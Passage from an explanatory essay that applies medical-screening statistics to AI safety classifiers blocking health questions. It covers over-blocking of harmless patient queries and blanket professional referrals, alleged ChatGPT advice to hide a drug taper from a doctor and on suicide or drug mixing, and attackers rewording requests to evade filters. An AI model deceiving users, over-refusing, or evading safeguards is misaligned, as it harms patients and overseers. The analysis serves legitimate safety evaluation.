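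Neither figure is a predictive value, but a flag rate sets an upper limit on one. A filter can't correctly flag more harmful sessions than there are, so the predictive value can't exceed the base rate divided by the flag rate. If one session in 10,000 were harmful and the filter flagged 5% of sessions, at most 0.2% of flagged sessions would be harmful, even if the filter caught every harmful session.

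In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. If the improvement applied equally to the audit's questions, the filter would now reroute about 7% of them. In the example of a million questions, the predictive value would rise from 0.02% to 0.13% if sensitivity stayed at 95%. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally flags harmful content and dual-use research, but gave no figure for sensitivity in its announcement.

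### Checking flagged questions twice

A filter can send the questions it flags to a second, more accurate classifier, just as a suspicious mammogram leads to a further test, and block only the questions that both classifiers flag. The combined sensitivity is then the product of the two sensitivities, and the combined false-positive rate is the product of the two false-positive rates, as long as the second classifier's rates are measured on questions that the first one flagged.

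Suppose the second check confirms 80% of the harmful requests that reach it and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless questions. Applied to the same million questions, it gives these results:

| False-positive rate of first check | Checks | Harmful blocked | Harmful let through | Harmless blocked | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | One | 95 | 5 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1% | Two | 76 | 24 | 500 | 13.2% |
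| 48.6% | One | 95 | 5 | 485,951 | 0.02% |
| 48.6% | Two | 76 | 24 | 24,298 | 0.3% |

The second check makes a block about 14 times as likely to be right, but it also lets through nearly five times as many harmful requests. The real gain could be smaller, because the first classifier has already wrongly flagged the harmless questions that reach the second. If both react to the same words, they will tend to make the same mistakes.

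*Exstill* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all described how they screen traffic, usually by running a low-compute check on everything and a stronger one on whatever it flags. These systems also check the model's reply as it appears, so not all their blocks are preemptive.

Anthropic has published the most detail. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a filter for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the main model already produces while processing text. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to refuse. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, but the system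 flagged only 0.05% of queries for refusal. The probe can escalate exchanges often because a false alarm at that stage leads only to another check.

At a base rate of one in 10,000, the predictive value is at most 20% if the flag rate is 0.05%, and at most 0.2% if the flag rate is 5%. The actual value is unknown. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. The two rates are nearly equal if harmful queries are rare, but the predictive value depends on the small difference between them.

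It is also unclear how much the second stage reduces sensitivity. Cunningham and colleagues invited people to attack an earlier two-stage version and a single classifier that checked everything. The attackers found five serious weaknesses in 569,000 attempts on the two-stage system and two in 226,000 on the single classifier, almost identical rates. But both counts are tiny, and the two-stage system used newer models, which could have hidden a loss of sensitivity.

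The loss can be large if the first stage is poor. *Escalate or Close* (2026) tested filters for attacks on websites. A stronger model called Jev flagged 98% of recent attacks when it checked all the traffic, but only 73% when a simple set of rules chose which requests it checked. For one type of attack that bypasses a login, the two-stage system flagged just 29%. The rules had given 80% of those requests a score of zero, so Jev had little chance to catch them.

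Google's version, described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), uses a probe with two thresholds and sends the cases in between to a more expensive language model. Developers can pay for more checking by moving the thresholds further apart, which sends more cases to the language model.

OpenAI reports accuracy figures for both stages of the biology filter on its ChatGPT agent. The first stage checks only whether a conversation is about biology, not whether it is dangerous. It caught 96% of biology conversations, and 73.7% of what it flagged was about biology. The second stage is a reasoning model that looks for dangerous content. It caught 83.8% of the dangerous examples in a test set, and 64.7% of the examples it flagged were dangerous.

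That 64.7% doesn't apply to real traffic, because OpenAI filled the test set with borderline cases and attacks that had beaten an earlier version. If half the test examples were dangerous, the second stage must have wrongly flagged about 46% of the harmless ones. With the same error rates and one dangerous conversation in 1,000, its predictive value would be about 0.2%. The real predictive value is probably higher, because ordinary biology questions should be easier to clear than the test examples. OpenAI favoured sensitivity over predictive value and accepted that the filter would sometimes block safe uses. When it reused the filter for GPT-5, OpenAI considered refusing too many harmless queries a more likely error than letting risky content through.

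### What a low predictive value can show

A filter with a low predictive value can still be worthwhile if each correct block prevents enough harm. In the example, the harm prevented by one correct block must outweigh the harm caused by 105 false alarms at a false-positive rate of 1%, and by 5,115 at a rate of 48.6%.

The base rate is also unknown, and the predictive value is very sensitive to it. With a sensitivity of 95%, the formula gives:

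| Harmful share of questions | Predictive value at a false-positive rate of 1% | At 48.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 1.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 0.02% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 0.002% |

Some criticisms of a filter don't depend on the base rate. Sensitivity can't exceed 100%, so a block by a filter with a false-positive rate of 48.6% can raise the odds that a question is harmful by a factor of at most about 2.1. If the audit's questions were nearly all harmless and typical of what people ask, a block by the June filter was therefore very weak evidence against the person asking. And if two filters screen the same traffic with the same sensitivity, the one with the lower predictive value must be blocking more harmless questions, whatever the base rate.

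Developers could measure the predictive value without knowing the base rate by having experts label a random sample of blocked questions. Anthropic should have the data for this, because when it launched Fable 5 it said it would keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to help identify false positives. Experts would still struggle to label dual-use questions. Measuring sensitivity would take far more work. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the filter lets through about 990,000 of the million questions, and only five of those are harmful. Reviewers would have to read about 200,000 of them to expect to find one harmful question.

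A screening programme can also raise its predictive value by choosing whom to test. The lung trial scanned only heavy smokers, partly because cancer is more common among them. An assistant open to everyone can't select its users, but it can exempt people from blocking if they are very unlikely to be dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI have set out plans to give vetted biologists access with fewer restrictions. Such researchers probably cause many false alarms, so exempting them should raise the share of blocks that are correct.

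### When people adapt to the filter

Unlike tumours in a screening programme, people who want forbidden help change their wording to avoid detection. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Sensitivity measured on old attacks may therefore overstate the share of new ones that a filter would catch.

A developer watching the flag rate would get little warning of a drop in the filter's sensitivity. If disguised requests cut sensitivity from 95% to 50% while the false-positive rate stayed at 1%, the number of harmful requests that get through would rise from five to 50. Total blocks would fall only from 10,094 to 10,049.

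An attacker can also reword a blocked question and try again within seconds. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, more than half of attackers would succeed within 14 attempts. Their failed attempts would all count as true positives, so the filter's predictive value could rise even as most attackers eventually succeeded. The share of attackers stopped is therefore a better measure of protection than the share of dangerous questions blocked.

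Repeated attempts make attackers easier to identify. OpenAI expects that anyone trying to cause severe biological harm would have to probe its models for weeks or months, and it bans users it catches. In the example with a false-positive rate of 1%, two independent blocks would raise the probability that a user is dangerous from one in 10,000 to about 47%. But blocks on the same person's questions are rarely independent. The June filter rerouted most of the audit's questions mentioning cancer, so a patient asking about her own illness could have built up a long record of blocks.

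Some people may never try to misuse the assistant because they know the filter is there. This deterrence prevents harm without producing any true positives. It also lowers the base rate of dangerous questions and therefore the filter's predictive value, which would be zero if the filter deterred every attacker.

Developers adapt too, and their fixes sometimes block harmless requests. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. If attackers began to disguise their requests as patients' questions, a similar fix could block more questions from real patients.

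Disguising a request can also make the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a difficult science exam under two of the disguises that attackers had used. Its score fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. A filter may therefore reduce the harm from some of the requests it fails to block, but because the two disguises differed so much in their effect, attackers may be able to find others that reduce answer quality less.

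## What a false alarm costs the person who gets it

Whether 105 false alarms are acceptable for one correct block depends partly on how much harm each false alarm does. Researchers have studied that harm among women with false-positive mammograms since at least 1990. They know much less about how people are affected when a filter blocks their harmless health questions.

### False alarms add up

The chance of a false alarm from mammograms adds up over years of screening. Ho, Bissell and colleagues (2022), in *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*, analysed almost 3 million mammograms from 903,495 American women. About 8% of annual digital mammograms led a clinic to recall a woman who turned out not to have cancer. Over ten years of annual screening, the chance of at least one such recall was 56.3%, or 49.6% with a newer three-dimensional technique. With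 screening every two years, the chances were 38.1% and 35.7%. European programmes recall fewer women. *Cumulative risk of false positive test in relation to breast symptoms* puts the chance at 18% after ten visits between the ages of 50 and 69, and mentions estimates of 20% to 23% from Norway, Spain and the UK.

The chance of being blocked at least once also rises with the number of questions a person asks. If the Fable 5 filter now reroutes about 7% of health questions, as estimated earlier, someone who asked ten would have a 52% chance of at least one block, assuming the blocks were independent.

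### How long the distress lasts

*Long-Term Psychosocial Consequences of False-Positive Screening Mammography* (Brodersen and Siersma, 2013) followed 272 women in Denmark with false positives, 174 with breast cancer, and 864 with normal results from the same clinics on the same days. The women completed a questionnaire designed for breast screening at the start and after 1, 6, 18 and 36 months. It covered 12 outcomes, including anxiety, sleep and sexuality.

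Before their follow-up tests, the women with false positives scored 5.9 points higher for dejection, on a scale from 0 to 18, than the women with normal results, and the women who turned out to have cancer scored 6.3 points higher than those with normal results. The gap between the women with false positives and those with normal results shrank after the all-clear, but three years later the women with false positives were still worse off on all 12 outcomes. Four of the differences were significant at the 1% level.

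Brodersen and Siersma have no measurements from before the mammograms, so they can't rule out that the groups already differed. The 12 outcomes also overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. At six months, women with false positives reported changes in "existential values" about as large as those of women with cancer, but that scale counts changes for better as well as worse.

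*Consequences of False-Positive Screening Mammograms*, an American study by Tosteson, Fryback and colleagues, found little lasting harm. The researchers interviewed women by telephone shortly after a mammogram and reached 1,028 of them again a year later. On an anxiety scale from 20 to 80, women with false positives averaged 35.2 at first, compared with 32.7 for women with negative results. A year later, the two groups' anxiety scores did not differ significantly. Their scores on a standard measure of health-related quality of life did not differ significantly at either interview.

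*Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* suggests that the studies disagree because they used different questionnaires. The Danish study measured worries specific to breast screening, and the American one measured anxiety in general. An older Norwegian study, *Quality of life following a false positive mammogram* (Gram, Lund and Slenker, 1990), supports this explanation because it covered both. Eighteen months after a false positive, 29% of the 126 women interviewed were anxious about breast cancer, compared with 13% of women with negative results, yet the two groups reported the same quality of life. Seven of the 126 called the false alarm the worst thing they had ever experienced. The typical harm therefore seems to be a lasting worry limited to breast cancer, though a small minority are affected much more badly.

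These findings are a poor guide to how a blocked user feels, because a woman who gets a recall letter learns that she may have cancer, and a block contains no news about the user's health. But a patient who asks about her chances of survival and gets no answer may still take the block to mean that they are poor.

### Women who don't come back

Evidence on what women do after a false alarm is more relevant to AI assistants. *Association Between False-Positive Results and Return to Screening Mammography* (2024) followed just over a million American women through 3.5 million mammograms. After a negative result, 76.9% returned for screening within 9 to 30 months. The fall in that share after a false positive depended on what the clinic recommended:

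| Recommendation after the false positive | Change in share returning |
|---|---|
| More images straight away, and nothing further | −1.9 percentage points |
| Biopsy | −10.0 points |
| An early repeat examination | −15.9 points |

Clinics recommend an early repeat test when a finding is probably harmless but they want to check it again. This recommendation left women in doubt the longest and discouraged more of them from returning than a biopsy did. Some of the women who did not return may have gone to clinics outside the study.

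Surveys of women's intentions suggested the opposite. In Tosteson and colleagues' survey, 26% of women with false positives said they had become more likely to attend screening, compared with 14% of women with negative results. Gram and colleagues found that 98% of women with false positives said they would attend again. *Subsequent attendance in a breast cancer screening program after a false-positive result* (Squillace, Pizzi and colleagues, 2021) found that 80.2% of 4,847 women in Bologna actually did. Attendance records are better evidence than stated plans, but the size of the effect clearly varies between programmes.

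*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes population data in which a false positive reduced later attendance by only about 3%, but the women who stayed away had more than three times the odds of a cancer appearing between screening rounds. Those women may have differed in other ways, so staying away may not account for the whole increase.

If users of AI assistants behave similarly, an immediate answer from a fallback model should drive away few of them, and a refusal that leaves their question unanswered should drive away more. Nobody has tested this.

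### What a blocked user might lose

In their audit of Fable 5, Adiniaev and colleagues measured how often two of the six possible costs below could arise. The audit included no patients, and they make no claim about what users do after a block.

| Possible cost | How often it arises | How much harm it does |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Not measured | Inferred from screening |
| A weaker answer | Rerouting measured, answer quality not | Inferred from comparisons of other models |
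| Half an answer | Measured in the audit | Asserted |
| Implied suspicion | Not measured | Asserted |
| Lost trust | Not measured | Inferred from screening |
| A move to a worse source | Not measured | Asserted, with some evidence against it |

Fallback probably delays a user by seconds, while a refusal delays them for as long as it takes to find an answer elsewhere. *Waiting time and the psychosocial consequences of false-positive mammography* (Heleno, Siersma and Brodersen, 2015) revisits the 272 Danish women with false positives from screening. Those who had waited longer for the all-clear, in some cases over 120 days, were not significantly more distressed afterwards than those who got it at the recall visit. People also tolerate short delays that serve a purpose. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), users valued an assistant that asked them questions first, even when this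 delayed the answer by several turns. Neither finding covers emergencies, where a delay could cause physical harm.

A person whose question is rerouted by a false alarm may get a weaker answer. Nobody has published a comparison of Fable 5 and its June fallback, Claude Opus 4.8, on the rerouted questions, but comparisons of other models show that the choice of model can matter. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models on 150 patients' questions about breathing and lung problems. ChatGPT-5.5 gave clinically acceptable answers to 88.0%, Gemini 3.5 Flash to 81.3% and Grok 4.1 to 74.0%. All three did worse on the riskier questions.

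The same model can rank high on one test and low on another. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), experts rated answers to questions that clinicians had asked while treating patients. GPT-5.5 came last of four tools for accuracy, while Opus 4.8 was close to the average. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases and found no overall improvement with newer versions in judging whether someone needed a doctor.

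The loss from fallback may therefore be small for each user, but it affects many people. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a million questions, fallback turned an acceptable answer into an unacceptable one for 2% of the harmless questions blocked. At a false-positive rate of 48.6%, about 9,700 people would get a bad answer because of the filter, compared with about 200 at a rate of 1%.

Adiniaev and colleagues worry more about answers cut off by safety interruptions than about rerouted questions, because the reader may miss the qualification that usually follows. The argument is plausible, but they had no readers to test it on.

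A patient may take a block to mean that the company suspects her of planning something. A false alarm in screening doesn't imply this, because nobody blames a woman for her X-ray. Anthropic acknowledges that users experience its safety margin as the model declining reasonable requests, but that isn't evidence that they feel accused.

**Lost trust.** A user who gives up on an assistant after a block also loses the answers that the filter would have let through. Someone put off by a block on a question about surviving cancer might never ask how to tell whether a breast lump is cancerous. Fable 5 fully answered that question in the audit, and the answer could lead to an early diagnosis. Women are less likely to return for screening after a false-positive mammogram, which makes this worry reasonable, although skipping a mammogram is much easier than suppressing a question about a lump.

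Most people who leave an assistant probably turn to a search engine. In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people online and found that 98% used search engines for health information, while 21% used chatbots. Many more people use chatbots now, but most probably still know how to use a search engine. It is harder to say whether switching to one leaves them worse off.

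### The trial of chatbots against usual sources

The cost of a block depends on what the person would otherwise have received:

cost of a block = value of the main model's answer − value of what the person gets instead + cost of the interruption

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared the first two quantities directly. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about illness at home, ranging from a common cold to a bleed around the brain, and agreed on the right response to each. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 British adults worked through up to two scenarios each. For each scenario, they chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind.

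Bean and colleagues randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the last group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the NHS's.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. People without a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as those with one, and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

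In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but users often didn't include it in their final answers. The models also gave inconsistent advice. When two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

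In their summary of the trial, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off with online searches or their own judgment. The results support this for naming conditions but show no significant difference for choosing care. On average, a British adult who lost access to one of these chatbots in 2024 and used the NHS website instead would have made equally good decisions about care. Some people could still have made much better decisions with a chatbot and others much worse ones, as the two opposite answers about the bleed suggest.

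The trial is weaker evidence about blocking than it first appears, because it tested questions about what might be wrong and what to do about it, which the June filter hardly ever blocked. The filter mostly blocked questions about what a disease was or whether someone would survive it. The trial doesn't show whether a chatbot is better or worse than a website at explaining a prognosis.

The participants also differed from blocked users in two ways. Bean and colleagues assigned them to a chatbot, whereas blocked users chose their assistant, perhaps because it had helped them before. And the comparison group went directly to their usual sources, without first spending time on a question that got no answer.

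### Newer models and later trials

Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o. Bean and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on performance but doubt that better test scores will automatically help real users.

Tests of newer models without users give mixed results. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined the health feature that OpenAI launched in January 2026. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), the feature recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have handled at home. The test format may explain some of these errors. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) found that five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, chose the right level of urgency in 63.6% of cases when they had to pick from fixed options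 and 70.1% when they could reply naturally. GPT-5.3 Instant, added later, reached 81.5% with natural replies. But written cases leave out the user, who was the main source of trouble in the Bean trial.

A much larger study suggests that better design can overcome part of that problem. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their own symptoms, to one of five versions of an assistant built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four drew out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and were on average 27.6% more accurate than the user-led version. In 517 cases with a diagnosis from the participant's own clinician, the assistant's list was also more likely to include the correct condition than lists by doctors who read the same conversations.

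These results make it likely that a blocked user now loses more than one did in 2024. They don't show how much, because Breda and colleagues had no comparison group without AI and scored the assistant's diagnoses rather than the decisions people made afterwards. The doctors also could only read transcripts and couldn't ask their own questions.

A trial could measure the loss directly by taking the questions that a filter blocks and randomly assigning people to the main model, the fallback model or their usual sources. Comparing the main-model group with the fallback group would show how much people lose when the fallback model answers instead. Comparing the main-model group with the usual-sources group would show most of what they lose when the assistant refuses.

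### Who bears the cost

Some women are more likely than others to get a false alarm from screening. Ho and colleagues found that among women in their forties who had annual digital mammograms, the ten-year chance of a false positive was 39.7% for those with almost entirely fatty breasts and 74.2% for those with mostly dense tissue. A false alarm can also affect some groups more than others. The attendance study found that a recommendation for an early repeat examination reduced return visits by 20 to 25 points among Asian and Hispanic women, compared with 15.9 points overall.

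The June filter most affected questions about cancer, pregnancy and infection. Adiniaev and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 876 Chinese cancer survivors, of whom 40.6% had used generative AI and 51.3% intended to use it for information about life after cancer. They were most willing to use it for low-risk tasks such as explaining a test report, which also expose a filter to disease names.

**Language.** There is little evidence that false alarms affect speakers of some languages more than others. In *HealMed*, GPT-4o's few refusals came mostly in Swahili and Zulu, but that benchmark counted the model's own refusals, not blocks by a filter. The Fable 5 audit used questions in English. A filter trained mainly on English could block more harmless questions in other languages if it misreads ordinary words, or fewer if it fails to recognise the words it looks for.

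People who have no doctor and struggle to judge search results probably lose more from a refusal, because their alternatives are worse. This is an inference, since nobody has compared blocked users with and without access to care. *CARE-Bench* notes that patients use chatbots at night and before they reach a clinician, and that 36% of American adults had basic or below-basic health literacy in an earlier national survey. The comparison group in the Bean trial, by contrast, could rely on the NHS website and a health service they knew. People without a doctor would also be more exposed to a wrong answer, because no clinician would be there to correct it.

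A filter that reacts to biomedical terms could well block doctors and nurses more often than patients, because clinicians use more technical vocabulary. A doctor turned away by a general assistant might get a better answer from OpenEvidence, an AI tool built for clinicians. In the expert evaluation of real clinical questions, it scored well above Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for accuracy.

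Losing AI help altogether may also harm a clinician's patients less than one would expect. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a language model in their record system. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the patients whose clinicians had AI help and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore doesn't rule out a real benefit, but failures were so rare that even a 45% reduction would prevent only about one per 100 patients.

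## What a missed block costs

If a filter lets a dangerous question through, the person who asked may be harmed by following a bad answer, or may use a good answer to harm someone else. Harm to askers has much more evidence behind it. Doctors have graded chatbots' answers and published a case of poisoning, and several families have gone to court. Evidence of harm to others consists mainly of a few lawsuits. Biological attacks, the harm that developers fear most, are too rare for anyone to estimate the risk from past incidents.

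### How often answers are unsafe

Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, put 222 questions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3 in late 2024. All the questions sought advice, such as how to treat a baby's fever, and 91 came from HealthSearchQA, which the Fable 5 audit also used. Doctors graded the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They marked an answer as problematic if it fell below the standard of a specialist's written reply, and as unsafe if any part of it could harm a patient who followed it.

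Claude's answers were unsafe 5.0% of the time, Llama's 13.1% and GPT-4o's 13.5%, with Gemini in between. The share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6% to 43.2%. Several answers recommended giving water to babies, which can kill them. When a parent asked what to do about a suicidal child, Llama didn't mention going to an emergency department.

Only one doctor graded each answer, the study didn't compare the answers with doctors' own replies, and the models are old. Draelos and colleagues note that 43 million Americans ask chatbots a medical question at least once a month, so even a 5% rate of unsafe answers would mean over 2 million a month. These answers could injure someone, but the number of actual injuries depends on how many people follow the advice and how often it hurts them. If one unsafe answer in 1,000 led to an injury, there would be about 2,150 injuries a month, compared with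 about 20 if one in 100,000 did.

Blocking would be a poor remedy for most of these answers, because the questions were harmless. A misuse filter should let through a question about mucus in a child's throat, so an unsafe answer to it isn't a false negative for that filter. A filter meant to prevent bad advice would have to predict a mistake before the model answers, and the question's wording is weak evidence of one. All four chatbots gave acceptable answers to 80 of the questions and problematic answers to nine. On the other 133, at least one chatbot gave an acceptable answer and at least one gave a problematic answer, so blocking the question would have denied some users a good answer.

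The most common fault was not asking for details, such as the child's age. A model can fix that by asking a follow-up question, and a second check on the finished answer could catch some of the remaining errors. The June filter on Fable 5 offered little protection of this kind because it hardly ever rerouted questions about diagnosis or treatment. Draelos and colleagues chose that type of question because bad advice on it is most dangerous.

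### A man who replaced his table salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and developed hallucinations. Bromide harms the nervous system and the skin. *Risks to human and animal health from the presence of bromide* reviews case reports in which its effects on adults included drowsiness and rashes.

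The man's doctors never saw his conversation, so they couldn't establish what ChatGPT had told him. When they asked an older version what could replace chloride, its suggestions included bromide. The answer mentioned that context mattered, but included no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride in some chemical uses, such as cleaning, so there would be little reason for a filter to block a question about it. If ChatGPT's answer did cause the poisoning, asking the man whether he planned to eat the substance would probably have prevented it.

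### The lawsuit over an epilepsy drug

In October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Wan had epilepsy and had taken the anti-seizure drug lamotrigine for years. KIRO 7's *Seattle woman’s family sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT coached her off medication* (2026) reports the central allegation that she went from her regular dose to nothing in about 25 days, following a schedule created with ChatGPT. According to the lawsuit, no doctor had recommended this.

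Wan had lost her job and feared that her speech and memory problems would stop her finding another. The lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT sped up the reductions, described her symptoms as part of recovery and at one point advised her not to tell her doctor about the plan, according to WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026). She died on 12 February 2026, and the medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

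The court has yet to test these claims, and it may struggle to decide what caused her death. *“华人女工程师癫痫离世”背后* (in the Chinese magazine 新周刊, 2026) reports that the drug in her body was at about a fifth of the lowest effective level. Her neurologist said he would never have considered taking her off it. But this kind of sudden death also occurs in people who take their medication, and according to the lawsuit Wan was already having four to ten seizures a month.

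If ChatGPT had refused to draw up a schedule, Wan might have kept taking the drug or spoken to her neurologist. But she might have stopped anyway, as she had come off epilepsy drugs twice before ChatGPT existed. Stopping abruptly, without a schedule, can trigger seizures.

Blocking Wan's later messages could have done harm. The New York Times examined the chat logs and found that she had raised concerns about the reductions at least 158 times. ChatGPT only occasionally told her to talk to her doctors. Each of those messages was a chance to tell her to stop the taper and get medical help, and a filter that blocked the message would have removed that chance. Her requests for a faster taper and her worries about its effects probably used similar words, so a filter that checked one message at a time could not easily have separated them. It would also have stopped some patients from asking about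 a taper that their own doctor had prescribed.

A lawsuit over an overdose is a better argument for refusal. Sam Nelson died in May 2025, aged 19, and his parents allege that ChatGPT told him he could safely combine kratom, a herbal drug, with the anti-anxiety medicine Xanax, CBS News reports. According to the complaint, as described by PPC Land (2026), an earlier model refused to answer his questions about drugs, but GPT-4o later answered them. If so, continued refusals would have kept ChatGPT from giving him this advice, though he could have looked for it elsewhere. Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* reports that on the day he died, he told ChatGPT that kratom was making him nauseous, and it allegedly suggested Xanax although he hadn't asked about it. A refusal at that point would have prevented the suggestion, but he also needed a warning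 against mixing the two.

### Questions about suicide

When someone asks about suicide, details of a method could help them die, while a refusal could leave them on their own just after they had reached out. The same question may also come from a worried parent, a nurse or a novelist.

In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, McBain and colleagues (2025) asked 13 clinicians to rate the risk of 30 questions about suicide on a five-level scale, then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. None of the chatbots directly answered the highest-risk questions, while ChatGPT and Claude always answered the lowest-risk ones. Between these extremes, the level of risk made little difference to whether a chatbot answered.

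Testing the chatbots only on the two extremes would have produced spectrum bias, making them seem to judge risk very well. McBain and colleagues measured how often the chatbots answered, which doesn't show whether an answer or a refusal would have helped the person asking.

A question may also show no sign of danger. Draelos and colleagues cite a test in which a user mentioned losing a job and then asked about tall bridges in New York. GPT-4o expressed sympathy and listed some. A filter for words about suicide would have found none, and one that blocked questions about bridges would mostly have blocked harmless questions from tourists. The best reply would have recognised the possible connection, left out the list and asked whether the user was safe. Only a capable model can reply that way, and a preemptive block would have stopped it from replying at all.

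The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT advised him on how to kill himself (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). If that is true, ChatGPT should have withheld the advice. But a block that only withholds advice may still leave a suicidal teenager without help. A notice about a policy violation could feel like a rejection, whereas a message with a crisis line gives the user a way to get help.

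### Emergencies

In an emergency, the danger is that an assistant tells someone to wait. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health over three days in January 2026 and found that it treated 51.6% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. They used cases written by clinicians and required the assistant to choose one of four lettered options. They also told it to rely only on the information in the message and to choose an option even if it would normally ask a question first.

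Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, suspected that these rules had caused many of the errors. Their preprint is an early version of the study of five newer models described above, which later took a more cautious title. They gave each model the same severe asthma attack 25 times with the lettered options and 25 times with a free choice of words. The table shows how often each model recommended the right level of care:

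| Model | Lettered options | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

In their main experiment, all five models also correctly handled every trial of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes and the other emergency featured prominently in the original study.

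The replication gives good reason to distrust 51.6% as an estimate of what happens to real users, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't access the product in Australia, so they tested general models. Language models wrote their 17 cases, and the two models that judged the free-text answers were among the five tested. The format doesn't explain every failure. With the original study's exact prompts, GPT-5.2 recognised the emergency in all 32 trials, but Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 16. Removing the restrictions from those prompts helped some models and hurt others.

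Even if the 51.6% figure were accurate, blocking emergency questions without giving advice would make matters worse. Out of 100 people with an emergency, about 48 would have received the right advice from the assistant, and none would receive it from a bare refusal. A refusal that told everyone to call an ambulance would give all 100 the right advice, but it would also send ambulances to many people whose similar symptoms were harmless.

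Chatbots already tend to err in that direction. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026) examined 908 answers by four models to real patients' questions and found that 97% advised the patient to consult a professional, at least if symptoms persisted. More urgent cases drew more urgent advice, but Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3 each told patients outright to see a professional in 89% of their answers. Raters judged that online advice was enough to start with in 34% of the cases, so each of the two models must have sent at least two-thirds of those milder cases to a professional. Patients who receive the same advice for every complaint may learn to ignore it.

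### Harm to other people

A woman who sued OpenAI in April 2026 alleges that her former boyfriend used GPT-4o to write false clinical-style reports describing her as abusive and dangerous. He then sent them to her family, friends and clients, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). A more capable model would have made the harm worse, because its reports would have been more convincing. A refusal might have prevented some of the harm, or at least slowed him down, since the complaint emphasises how quickly he could produce many long documents. Falling back to a slightly weaker model would probably have achieved little, because it could also have written a plausible report. A filter would have had trouble distinguishing his requests from those of a psychologist writing up a real patient.

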